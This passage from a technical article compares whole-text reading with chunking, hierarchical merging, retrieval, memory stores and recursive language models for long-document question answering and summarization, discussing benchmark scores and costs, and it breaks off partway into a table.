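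Models can still fail hard tasks at lengths where they do well on easier ones. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier versions, but all their scores dropped sharply as the tasks got harder. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records like those insurers review. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra is close behind at 41.7%. These pass rates don't show how much of the failure comes from length, since piecing together a patient's history from scattered records is hard at any length.

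A document's token count poorly predicts whether a current model can read it whole. The way its parts depend on each other may predict this better.

### The same methods on five kinds of document

Guo and colleagues tested this with question answering on five datasets. They compared whole-text reading with four methods:

- Retrieval cuts the document into chunks of 512 tokens and gives the model the 15 most similar to the question.
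- Chain of Agents is incremental updating with a question. Each call contains the question, a chunk of up to 8,192 words and the notes from the previous call. A final call answers from the last set of notes.
- MemoryBank goes through chunks of 512 tokens, builds up a layered memory of summaries and details, and retrieves from that memory.
- ReadAgent divides the text into pages of up to 1,200 words, writes the gist of each, and uses the gists to choose up to three pages to reread in full.

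These are the F1 scores with GPT-4o mini:

| Dataset | Documents | Average tokens | Whole text | Retrieval | Chain of Agents | MemoryBank | ReadAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | novels and film scripts | 29,837 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| MultiFieldQA | texts from several fields | 7,119 | 54.2 | 53.3 | 45.1 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Qasper | research papers | 5,026 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
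| MuSiQue | relevant and irrelevant passages | 16,269 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 50.1 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | several Wikipedia passages | 7,475 | 55.4 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.4 | 52.5 |

Chain of Agents scored 22% lower than whole-text reading on the novels and scripts in NarrativeQA, but 28% higher on 2WikiMultihopQA. The pattern was similar with three small open models, Phi-3-mini and two versions of Qwen2.5. With these, it scored 32% to 40% lower on NarrativeQA and 14% to 37% higher on 2WikiMultihopQA.

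Guo and colleagues conclude that whether a method helps doesn't depend on the model. This is true for these two datasets, but on MuSiQue the effect of Chain of Agents ranged from a gain of 28% with GPT-4o mini to a loss of 6% with Qwen2.5 7B.

They blame the losses on cross-chunk dependency. In one of their examples, a story has two characters, Rogers and Hearn, who plan to raid a gang called the Bad Bloods. Midway through, the plan turns out to be a feint, and the real target is another gang, the Sinsings. Chain of Agents recorded the original plan in its notes and never corrected it, so it gave the Bad Bloods as the target of the final raid. With the whole text, the model answered correctly. As with the forged letter, a later passage changes the meaning of an earlier one, but here the earlier fact stayed in the notes.

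Much of the table can't reflect the effect of splitting, though. The average document in Qasper, MultiFieldQA and 2WikiMultihopQA is well under 8,192 words, so Chain of Agents would usually have put it in a single chunk. The 28% gain on 2WikiMultihopQA and the 13% loss on Qasper must come mostly from something else, probably the notes. 2WikiMultihopQA questions, such as where a film's director was born, often require several facts, and writing notes gives the model a chance to work through the steps before it answers. On Qasper's research papers, answering from notes may lose detail. Guo and colleagues didn't test whole-text reading with a note-taking step, which would have separated the effect of the notes from that of splitting.

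Chain of Agents regularly split documents only on NarrativeQA, with about three chunks per document, and MuSiQue, with about two. The other methods used much smaller pieces, and with GPT-4o mini their effects were also smaller, ranging from a 15% loss to an 11% gain.

### Measuring how much passages depend on each other

Guo and colleagues propose the *Document Context Dependency Score* to predict when splitting will hurt. A program divides the document into chunks of 512 words. GPT-4o mini then compares each chunk with each of the three before it and judges whether the earlier chunk is needed to understand the later one. The earlier chunk might define a term, show who "he" is, or contain the premises of an argument.

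If E is 1 when chunk i depends on an earlier chunk and 0 when it doesn't, the score of chunk i is

S(i) = [E(i, i−1) + E(i, i−2) + E(i, i−3)] ÷ 3

The document's score is the average of S over all chunks from the fourth onwards.

Take a story with five chunks. In chunk 1 the heroine receives a letter, chunk 2 describes the village's old dam, and in chunk 3 she shows the letter to her uncle. In chunk 4 he recognises the handwriting, and in chunk 5 the dam bursts. Chunk 4 depends on chunks 1 and 3 but not on chunk 2, so it scores 2/3. Chunk 5 depends on chunk 2 but not on chunks 3 and 4, so it scores 1/3. The story's score is

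(2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 0.5

Suppose chunk 1 also mentions that the heroine's brother can't swim, and in chunk 5 he jumps into the flood to save a child. Nothing in between mentions him, so a reader needs chunk 1 to understand the danger he is in. The score stays the same, because the program only looks for connections within about 2,000 words and never compares chunk 5 with chunk 1. The connections whose loss does the most damage when a book is split can span hundreds of pages. Chain of Agents would also keep most of the connections the program measures, because its chunks are 16 times as long and only about one in eight of the compared pairs would fall in different chunks.

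The datasets scored as follows, based on 20 documents from each:

| Dataset | Dependency score |
|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.97 |
| Qasper | 0.97 |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.93 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.40 |
| MuSiQue | 0.55 |

With GPT-4o mini, Chain of Agents did worse than whole-text reading on the three datasets with high scores and better on the other two, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. Those two join separate passages into one input, so the score may only separate single documents from collections, which a person could do at a glance. It doesn't distinguish research papers from novels, although retrieval with GPT-4o mini gained 2% on one and lost 12% on the other. The judgements are reasonably good, matching those of human annotators 84.6% of the time.

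### Shuffling the novels

Guo and colleagues then tried to show that lost connections cause the difference. They cut the NarrativeQA texts into chunks and shuffled half of the chunks, then all of them. If whole-text reading does better because it uses the order of the story, it should lose more from shuffling than the other methods do.

The gap did narrow for retrieval, Chain of Agents and MemoryBank, with both GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B. This is better evidence than the comparison between datasets, because the novels and questions stayed the same. It supports the idea that whole-text reading benefits from connections between passages.

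The dependency score does less well here, falling only from 0.965 to 0.924 with half the chunks shuffled and to 0.928 with all of them shuffled. Guo and colleagues suggest that moving the remaining chunks restored some connections. But it would be odd for a fully scrambled novel to keep 96% of its local dependencies. GPT-4o mini may often have answered yes because two passages shared characters or a setting, whether or not one was needed to understand the other.

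Hong and colleagues found the opposite effect of shuffling. All 18 models they tested were better at finding a hidden sentence when the sentences around it were in random order. The results differ because the hidden sentence had no connection to the surrounding text, while answering a question about a plot often requires knowing what happened earlier.

### Choosing a method for each document

The routing method built on the score, called CoDaR, is simple. If a document's score is below a threshold, the program uses retrieval, Chain of Agents or whichever other method it has been paired with. Otherwise, it gives the model the whole text. Guo and colleagues set the threshold using 20 examples from each dataset and tested it on the rest. These are average F1 scores across the five datasets:

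| Method for low-scoring documents | Used on every document | Used with routing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Chain of Agents | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| MemoryBank | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| ReadAgent | 45.2 | 45.9 |

Routing helped in every case, though with ReadAgent, choosing at random between the two approaches scored slightly higher, at 46.4. With Chain of Agents, routing also beat choosing by question type (49.3) and reading the whole text first, then switching if the model judged its own answer poor (48.9).

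The table omits an obvious baseline, giving the model the whole text every time. This averaged 46.4 in the main experiment, on nearly the same questions. Compared with that score, routing was clearly worthwhile only with Chain of Agents, and perhaps with retrieval. It made almost no difference with MemoryBank and did slightly worse with ReadAgent.

The dependency score may not be necessary either. Picking the better of Chain of Agents and whole-text reading for each dataset, with hindsight, would average 51.7, more than routing achieved. Someone with 20 test questions about a given type of document could try both methods and use whichever scores higher.

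Calculating the score also takes a lot of computation for a single use. Each chunk appears in about six comparisons, so for the example book the program would make several hundred calls and read more than a million tokens, compared with 190,000 for reading the book once. Guo and colleagues point out that the program can reuse the score for later questions about the same book, but that doesn't help someone who wants one summary.

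They also tried routing for summarizing government reports and meetings. With Chain of Agents, ROUGE rose from 34.1 to 35.1 for the reports and from 24.3 to 28.5 for the meetings. They did not include whole-text reading in that comparison either.

It is hard to judge how far the question-answering results apply to summaries. Question answering may understate the damage from splitting, because the question directs the model to the relevant details. If every call contains the question "Who forged the letter?", the call for chunk 4 is much more likely to keep the letter than one that only asks for a summary. Question answering may also overstate the damage, because losing one fact can make an answer completely wrong but a summary only slightly worse. GPT-4o mini and the three open models are small and date from 2024. If they could use the connections in a 30,000-token story, a stronger model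 should do so better. But the example book is six times as long, and none of these experiments used a text that long.

### A hundred documents, one summary

Pratapa and Mitamura (2025) made the one direct comparison for summaries in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*. They gave four open models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, Command-R and Jamba 1.5 Mini) collections of roughly 100 documents and asked for a single short summary. All the methods worked from the same text, up to 128,000 tokens.

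In hierarchical merging, each document got its own summary, and later calls merged them in batches of up to 4,096 tokens. Incremental updating added one document at a time. Retrieval chose the most relevant documents, up to 32,000 tokens, and the model read those in one call. The measure compares the facts in each summary with those in a reference summary. These are averages over the four models:

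| Collection | Whole text | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and conversations, summarised for a query (SummHay) | 32.1 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 34.2 |
| Background to a news event (Background) | 13.6 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Related news articles (WCEP) | 30.0 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 29.5 |

Whole-text reading beat both hierarchical merging and incremental updating for every model on every collection, though sometimes by less than a point. The first author read the smaller Llama's summaries for 62 of the SummHay collections without knowing which method produced them, and picked the best and worst, allowing ties. Retrieval was rated best 45 times and whole-text reading 28 times, while hierarchical merging was rated worst 44 times.

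It is surprising that splitting did worse here, because separate articles are natural chunks and most can be understood alone. The important facts seem to be lost after the first step. Pratapa and Mitamura compared the intermediate summaries with the reference and found that the best of them contained more of these facts than either the final summary or the whole-text summary. A real system couldn't pick the best one, because that requires the reference, but the facts had clearly survived the first step. Hierarchical merging then made the summaries more abstract with each round and dropped names and numbers. In incremental updating, the model often found the right content but lost it again as irrelevant documents came in.

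On SummHay, Jamba's whole-text summaries scored 32.9 and its hierarchical summaries scored 15.1. The hierarchical summaries were longer, averaging 211 words against 110, so length doesn't explain the gap. Merging in larger batches, of up to 32,000 tokens, barely helped.

Irrelevant material hurt whole-text reading. When Pratapa and Mitamura removed the SummHay documents that contained none of the reference content, the larger Llama's whole-text score rose from 31.1 to 41.8. This also explains why retrieval did so well on SummHay, where a query shows what is relevant. Retrieval had less of an advantage on the other collections.

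All four models date from 2024 and were tested with only one prompt each. A brief trial with Gemini 1.5 on SummHay gave a similar ranking, with hierarchical merging far behind, but the summaries were unusually short. A newer model might merge much better, though it would probably also read the whole collection better.

### One fact or several

Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026), in *ChunkRank*, tested the simplest possible merge, which is to choose one chunk's answer and ignore the others. They cut long Wikipedia texts into chunks of 6,000 tokens and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same question about each. The model returned nothing if a chunk lacked the answer, and the program used the first answer it got. They then gave the same model each document whole. The scores are the percentages of answers that matched the expected one exactly:

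| Dataset | Questions | Separate chunks | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 100 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| TriviaQA | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA | 136 | 34.6 | 55.1 |

The methods tied on the first two datasets, where each answer is in one passage. Splitting also didn't save money, because it used 2% more input tokens. Reading the whole text won by more than 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two passages.

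The HotpotQA result is weaker evidence against chunking than it looks. Its texts average only 1,300 tokens, and Nautiyal and colleagues deliberately cut them into 256-token pieces to test the effect, so they warn against generalizing from it. The program also used only one answer, so it couldn't have combined two facts from different chunks. Passing both facts to a merging call might have recovered much of the loss.

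Splitting the text could in principle do better than tie with whole-text reading on single facts, if there were a better way to choose among the chunk answers. On TriviaQA, the correct answer was among them for 68% of the questions, while whole-text reading got 57% right. Reaching 68% would require choosing correctly every time, which nobody could do without knowing the answers. Nautiyal and colleagues tried several ways of choosing, including ranking by similarity to the question, but none reliably did better than taking the first answer.

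### What favours each approach

Splitting requires chunks that make sense alone and results that are easy to combine. The text messages in OOLONG meet both conditions, since whether a message is spam doesn't depend on the others, and ordinary code can add up the labels. Articles in the news collections can also be summarised separately, but the results are harder to combine. A 200-word summary of 100 articles requires deciding which facts matter most, and the summaries being merged no longer contain all the facts. With a novel, the chunks often don't make sense alone and the results are often hard to combine.

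The same document can therefore call for different methods for different tasks. Listing every letter in the example novel works well chunk by chunk, because the separate lists can be joined without losing anything. A model explaining how the forgery changes the plot should have the whole book. Interviews fall in between. The model has to read Ruth's whole transcript to detect her growing dependence on the software, but it doesn't need the transcripts of the other 29 nurses. Coding one complete transcript per call keeps the connections within each interview, although comparing the nurses still requires merging the results carefully.

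Irrelevant material in a document is a reason to give the model less text, but only if someone can identify that material in advance. A specific question makes this possible, which is why retrieval can match or beat reading the whole text on collections that include a query. A request for a general summary provides little to search for.

The benefit of reading the whole text depends on how well the model handles long input. A small model that fails at 64,000 tokens may do better with chunks even if the document is closely connected, because it couldn't have used the connections that splitting removes. Whole-text reading is the better default for a strong current model when the document is connected and fits comfortably in the model's context window. If many facts matter and the model tends to give up or skip items, as on OOLONG, it is worth trying both methods on a few documents with known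 answers.

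## Can better merging restore what splitting loses?

A merging call can't restore the forged letter if the summary of chunk 4 left it out, unless the call also has access to the book. Overlap and planner prompts are meant to prevent such losses during the chunk calls, but they helped only sometimes. Other methods give the merging call fuller notes, passages from the source or a description of what is missing, and some use the document's structure to decide what must be kept.

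### Notes that include their reasons

*LLM×MapReduce* is designed to answer questions about long texts. The call for each chunk returns the relevant facts, the reasoning connecting them to an answer, the answer, and a confidence score out of 5. If a chunk has nothing relevant, the call returns "no information" and the program drops that output. If the remaining outputs are too long for one merging call, an intermediate call condenses them into the same four fields.

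The scores are meant to settle conflicts between chunks. Two calls might score similar guesses differently, one giving a 4 and the other a 2, so every prompt includes the same scored examples. The examples concern Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete" gets 3.5, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

One published example asks where a character was sent to look for a cut-up newspaper. Two chunks lead to the answer "the garbage", with scores of 3.5 and 4. A third chunk mentions only newspaper stands outside some hotels and leads to the guess "a newspaper stand", with a score of 1.5. The merging call returns the correct answer, the garbage.

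Scores help less when a later passage overturns an earlier one. Suppose someone asks who wrote the letter in the example novel:

| Field | Chunk 4 | Chunk 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The heroine gets a letter signed by her father | Marta admits that she practised copying the father's handwriting |
| Reasoning | The signature names the writer | She probably did this to write the letter |
| Answer | The father | Marta |
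| Confidence | 5 | 3.5 |

If the merging call receives only the answers, it has no basis for choosing one. If it also receives the scores, it would wrongly choose the father, because a score measures how well one chunk supports an answer, not whether the answer is consistent with the rest of the book. With the facts, it could still choose correctly, because copied handwriting explains the signature.

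Zhou and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using Llama 3 70B with its window of 8,000 tokens:

| Version | Lookup tasks | English text tasks | Debugging code | Finding a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| Without shared scoring examples | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| Without these or the structured notes | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the structured notes, which add about 13 points on the English tasks, compared with about two for the shared scoring examples. The test doesn't separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning, so some of the gain may come from letting the model work through the problem before it answers.

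*LLM×MapReduce* mainly reduces aggregator noise and does little for summaries. Qwen2 72B averaged 54.7 over nine tasks when it read the whole text and 66.0 with the method, but over two-thirds of that gain came from a single lookup task. Its summary score rose only from 31.9 to 32.4. Its score for naming a masked speaker doubled from 23.0 to 46.5, which is surprising because Xu and colleagues had found that splitting hurts this task. Llama 3 70B scored only 17.5 on it with the same method, so the gain may not carry over to other models.

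Structured notes can also miss a clue that looks irrelevant in its own chunk. If the question is why the court freed the heroine's uncle, and chunk 3 mentions that he is left-handed, the call that processes chunk 3 may well omit that detail and return "no information".

### Passages from the source

Adeseye and colleagues used quotations to filter out unsupported themes before merging. Ou and Lapata, in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, used source text as material for the merge itself. They tried three ways of choosing passages from each chunk:

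- Extract: a program trained to pick out important sentences selects up to 20.
- Retrieve: a keyword search uses the chunk's summary as its query and returns the passages that match best, each about 100 tokens long.
- Cite: the model cites numbered passages as it writes the summary, and the program keeps the ones cited most often.

The chosen passages are about as long as the summary. The "Replace" version uses them instead of the summary in the next merge, while the "Support" version uses both.

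The tests used 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books, averaging 156,000 and 133,000 tokens. The main score, PRISMA, breaks each summary and an expert's summary into facts and measures how well the two sets match, so it penalises both unsupported facts and missing ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Passages chosen by | Court documents, Support | Court documents, Replace | Books, Support | Books, Replace |
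|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 49.7 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve | 49.8 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| Cite | 46.8 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 21.8 |

Plain hierarchical merging scored 48.2 on the court documents and 42.2 on the books. Compared with this, adding passages raised scores by one to three points with the first two methods and lowered them by about one with citations. Replacing the summaries with passages scored much worse, especially for books. Ou and Lapata read some of the resulting summaries and found that they often included casual dialogue and scene descriptions. An abstract summary can cover several events in the space that a few copied passages need for one.

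Some measures gave the opposite ranking. On AlignScore, which measures how faithful a summary is to its source, the Replace version with citations scored 78.4 for books, compared with 57.8 for plain merging. A summary full of trivial details can be perfectly faithful, so a system tuned on this score alone could produce very poor summaries.

Ou and Lapata also checked every claim in the summaries of one book. With extracted passages as support, 72.7% were correct, compared with 59.1% for plain merging. These percentages look like 16 and 13 claims out of 22, a difference of about three.

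Whole-text reading scored only 41.5 and 35.2, but it was at a disadvantage because the program cut off whatever didn't fit in Llama 3.1's 128,000-token window. Pratapa and Mitamura tested models from the same family on inputs that did fit, and found that whole-text reading beat plain merging.

This method mostly addresses distortion, where a statement's meaning changes as successive calls rewrite it. It is unlikely to recover the forged letter. If the summary of chunk 4 omits the letter, a search based on that summary will tend to find other passages. Later rounds choose only from the passages that earlier rounds kept, not from the full book.

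### Verbatim text or notes?

Chatbots with a long-term memory face a similar choice between storing conversations word for word and storing notes on them. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared the two within one system. One store held the conversation in pieces of 512 characters. The other held notes written by GPT-4o mini, such as facts, decisions and events, each with a short quotation. In both cases, the program searched the store for material relevant to a question, and GPT-4o used the results to answer it.

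| What GPT-4o could draw on | LoCoMo (about 26,000 tokens) | LongMemEval-S (about 115,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim pieces | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Notes | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| The whole conversation in one call | 59.9% | 60.6% |

(The last figure comes from the benchmark's creators, who used a different judge.)

Verbatim pieces scored clearly higher than notes on both tests, and adding notes to them made no significant difference. Part of the gap comes from length, since the pieces were longer than the notes. An tested this with a store of single verbatim sentences and attributed 6.6 of the gap's 16 or so points to length. The rest seems to come from detail lost in the notes. When the program randomly deleted a fifth of the tokens in each verbatim piece, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 35.5%. Random deletion is cruder than note-taking, though, because a decent note-taker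 drops the least useful words first.

The notes had to be written before anyone knew the questions. Of the 58 questions examined that the system got right with verbatim pieces and wrong with notes, 29% had no note containing the necessary fact. In another 40%, the fact appeared only in the accompanying text and not as a note of its own.

Notes did better than verbatim pieces in two situations. In artificial conversations where each planted fact fitted one of the note types, the system answered 81% of questions that combined several facts, against about 25% with verbatim pieces. On 446 unanswerable questions from LoCoMo, it declined to answer more often with notes, but still only 15% of the time, against 6.5% with verbatim pieces.

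Notes may be most useful as an index. The system in *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches the notes first, then follows a link from each one to the original dialogue. In the paper's analysis, notes lost 14.5% more of the wording of the expected answers than the dialogue did, but searching them found the relevant evidence more reliably than searching the raw text. The system also combines scattered facts about each person into a profile. With GPT-4o, its F1 score on LoCoMo was 50.2, against 47.4 for the best existing system tested, and removing either the dialogue or the profiles made it worse. A profile of Ruth might bring together her early refusal to use the software and her later dependence on it, if the notes recorded both.

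All of this helps with details that a note-taker would drop, but only when a question shows which details to fetch.

### Searching for what is missing

Min and Song (2026), in *Don't Scroll Back*, get the questions from the text itself. Their task is to summarise the latest 1,024 tokens of a conversation so that the summary makes sense on its own. The earlier conversation may run to 160,000 tokens.

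A small model first looks for statements that belong in the summary but depend on earlier context, which may be needed to explain who "he" is, what someone's situation was before, or why a group made a decision. For each gap, the model writes a search query that describes the missing information without guessing it. The program searches the earlier conversation by keyword and by meaning, then keeps the individual turns that best fit each query. It adds one turn per gap in each round until the memory reaches 1,024 tokens, so no single gap can use up all the space.

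This is the first method here that could plausibly recover the forged letter. The call for chunk 88 includes the passage where a forgery is exposed, so a search for the letter and its recipient could find it in chunk 4, even if every summary had left it out. The method therefore addresses cross-chunk dependency directly.

In the experiment, each system had the same limit on memory. The figures show how often the memory contained the evidence needed to fill a gap:

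| What the memory contained | Gaps with evidence |
|---|---|
| Turns found by searching for gaps | 70% |
| Passages found by searching with the current text | 54% |
| The most recent turns | 41% |
| A running summary | 36% |
| A hierarchical summary | 32% |

Both kinds of summary did worse than simply keeping the latest turns, even though they drew on the whole conversation.

The model didn't always use the evidence it had in memory. For unclear references to people or things, the gap search found the evidence 75% of the time, and the final summaries made the reference clear 57% of the time. When the model got the entire history, up to the limit of its window, it had the evidence for 79% of these gaps, but the summaries cleared up only 36%. They also covered much less of the current conversation. The summaries came from small models with at most 9 billion parameters, so a strong current model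 might handle the full history much better. Language models also wrote the answer key and did the grading.

The method only works if the model detects a gap. Nothing seems to be missing from the *Pride and Prejudice* passage that GPT-3 misidentified as a marriage proposal, so nothing would prompt a search. Ruth's story about the day the software was down also makes sense on its own, although it means more when read with her earlier refusal.

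Another approach is to look for gaps after the summary is finished. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write 6 to 12 questions about the source and try to answer them from the summary. The model then revises the summary using the source and the unanswered questions. The share of questions answerable from the summary rose from 0.55 to 0.77 for patents and from 0.54 to 0.73 for biomedical papers. For a set of scientific papers, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.59, while factual consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

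These gains are partly built in, because the same measure is used to guide the revision and to score it. The results for the scientific papers also suggest that revision can make a good summary worse. Summaries that started below 0.60 ended at an average of 0.604, while the overall average was 0.586. If these figures come from the same run, the summaries that started at 0.60 or higher must have ended below 0.586 on average, which is lower than where they started.

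This approach targets omission, but a dozen questions can't cover a novel. One of the model's questions would have to be about the letter, and the model would need the whole book in the call to write the revision.

### Using the structure of the document

*Text Summarization via Global Structure Awareness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GloSA-sum, a program that tries to protect themes and connections before cutting anything. It selects sentences from the source instead of writing new ones. The program turns each sentence into an embedding and gradually raises the distance at which two sentences count as linked. Sentences start out separate, then form groups that merge as the distance increases. The program treats groups that stay separate over a wide range of distances as the main themes. It also treats loops, where a chain of linked sentences leads back to its start, as a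 sign that the text returns to an earlier point.

The program puts sentences from the most persistent groups and loops into a protected pool. It then deletes the other sentences one at a time, starting with those least connected to the pool.

On government reports, removing the pool lowered ROUGE-1 from 55.5 to 50.2. Protecting the themes but not the loops gave 54.1, so the loops, which are supposed to capture links between distant passages, added only 1.4 points. Human raters gave the summaries 4.4 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.2 for the best competitor. The competitors were mostly systems from before large language models became the standard way to summarize documents.

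Despite its name, GloSA-sum splits long documents into segments and runs the whole analysis within each one, then joins the results and compresses them again. If the letter and its exposure are in different segments, the first round of deletions can't take their connection into account.

*Markov-Enhanced Clustering for Long Document Summarization* (Amari and Ben Ammar, 2025) groups chunks by topic, so that distant passages on the same subject can be summarised together. GPT-4o mini summarises each group. The program then orders these summaries by how often one topic follows another in the book, and a final model call merges them. On 187 books, this method scored 34.1 on ROUGE-1, against 24.0 when the model read each book whole. The ordering step contributed little, since the method scored 33.7 without it.

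The coherence score also rose, from 0.73 for whole-text reading to 0.86, but it measures how similar neighbouring sentences are, so a repetitive summary would score highly. The model reads only the five most typical chunks in each group. With 500 tokens per chunk and a practical limit of 22 groups, that is at most 55,000 tokens, or 29% of the example book. An unusual chunk, such as one containing a crucial letter, may never reach the model.

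### What the repairs cost

Passing on more material makes the merges longer. In the example book, the 93 chunk summaries come to 18,600 tokens, and adding passages of the same length doubles this to 37,200. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per merge, the first round then takes at least five calls instead of three, and there may be more rounds. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that the model can lose or invent something in each extra round. Raising the limit avoids the extra rounds but gives the model more to read in each merge. Ou and Lapata found that, with the smaller Llama model, increasing the merge size from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the Replace version's score for books from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the Support version's 38.4 at 8,000.

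Having the model write out its reasoning for each chunk also adds to the cost. If each of the 93 chunk calls produces 300 tokens of reasoning, those tokens cost about $1.12 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, compared with about $1.56 for summarising the whole book in one call. For people who run their own models, chunking can save time and hardware. In a test at 128,000 tokens, *LLM×MapReduce* was faster than whole-text reading and could run on two graphics processors, while whole-text reading needed at least four.

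Searching the source is fairly fast and inexpensive. Min and Song's gap search took about four seconds per summary on one processor, compared with under a second for ordinary retrieval. In An's experiment, verbatim pieces cost 65% more per question than notes, but the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $12.50 and $11.90.

A search can also miss passages, which is the bigger problem. Even the gap search found no evidence for 30% of the gaps, and a reader of the summary can't tell which passages it missed.

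## Does it help to let the model decide how to split the text?

In most of the procedures so far, a person chose the chunk size and the merging steps in advance. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave these choices to the model. A recursive language model is an ordinary model inside a program that works like this:

1. The program stores the document as a variable in a Python programming environment.
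2. The root model, which directs the work, gets the question, the document's length and a short sample of the text, but not the document itself.
3. The root model writes code. The code might print the first page, search for a word or cut the text at chapter headings. It can also send any piece of text to another model call with an instruction, and do this in a loop.
4. The program runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The root model gets only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
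5. The root model writes more code based on what it has learned, until it returns an answer.

In the tests with GPT-5 as the root model, the smaller GPT-5 mini processed the pieces. According to the root model's instructions, each call can take about 500,000 characters, so the example book would fit in two calls.

Those instructions also include worked examples, among them incremental updating and hierarchical merging with one round. But the root model can choose between these methods or mix them, and it can always reread the source. If the output of a call on chunk 88 of the example novel mentions a forged letter, the root model can search the book for letters and reread chunk 4.

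### A counting question and a question about pairs

The paper prints several complete runs. In one, Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, received a list of 3,182 general-knowledge questions from OOLONG. Each question belongs to one of six types, but the list doesn't give the types. The model had to determine whether questions that ask for a description or abstract concept, such as "What is a tonne?", are more or less common than those that ask for a number.

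The model printed the first lines, which showed one question per line. It then wrote a function that sends questions to another call for classification, ran it in a loop, and had the code count each type. The last step took 382 calls, and the whole run cost $0.38. The answer, "less common", was correct.

But the loop stopped after about 1,000 questions, so the model based its answer on a third of the list. That was enough to compare two types, but an exact count would have been far off. Code can guarantee that every line is read only if the model writes a loop that covers them all.

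Zhang and colleagues made a harder set of 20 questions, OOLONG-Pairs, from the same kind of data. For one of them, the model must list all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question about a description, an abstract concept or an abbreviation. Qwen3-Coder classified the users' 787 questions in eight batches. Code then found the 131 users who qualified and listed all 8,515 pairs.

At that point the model had its answer in a variable, but it tried to return the variable and failed. It checked the pairs, then repeated the classification several times with new calls. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, it wrote one itself instead of returning the variable, and that answer was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

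### Scores and costs

These are the average scores, with the average cost per question in brackets. The OOLONG documents had about 131,000 tokens, and the OOLONG-Pairs documents had about 32,000.

| Procedure | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one call | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
| Code, but no calls on pieces | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
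| Code and calls on pieces | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Pieces split again, up to two levels | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
| Pieces split again, up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

GPT-5's F1 score on the pairs task rose from at most 0.1 to 58.0. It scored 43.9 with code alone, so most of the gain didn't come from splitting the text between calls. A single call has to write out thousands of pairs one by one, while a few lines of code can generate them all.

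OOLONG-Pairs also doesn't test the kind of cross-chunk dependency that matters for a novel, where one passage can change the meaning of another. Its lines don't affect each other's meaning, and every condition in its 20 questions is about one user at a time, so model calls can classify the lines separately and code can then pair the users.

On OOLONG, calling a model on pieces of the text raised GPT-5's score by 12 points, equivalent to six of the 50 questions, at three times the cost. Costs varied widely between runs. Across all the tasks, the median run cost less than reading the whole text, but a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. The system was also slow because it made its calls one after another.

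None of this shows that the model chose a better split than a person would have. Showing that would require comparing it with a fixed program that passes every line to a model call and adds up the labels. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledged that such a program would work on this kind of data. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) proposes something similar, replacing the code the model writes with a small library of tested steps for splitting, filtering and combining, so that the maximum number of calls is known before the work starts.

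Letting the model choose makes more sense when reading everything would be wasteful. In another test, each question came with 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 answered 91% correctly at an average cost of $0.99 per question, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5 mini to read all the text once. In one run, GPT-5 searched for words such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", found a promising article, and passed it to other model calls to read. That works for a question with one answer, but a summary made this way would leave out whatever the model didn't think to search for.

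### Do more levels help?

GPT-5 did better on pairs when the calls on pieces could split those pieces further, but Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 with this second level of splitting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, since more levels mean more calls that write faulty code.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tasks with two other open models, on OOLONG texts of up to about 65,000 tokens:

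| Task | Model | Whole text | One level | Two levels |
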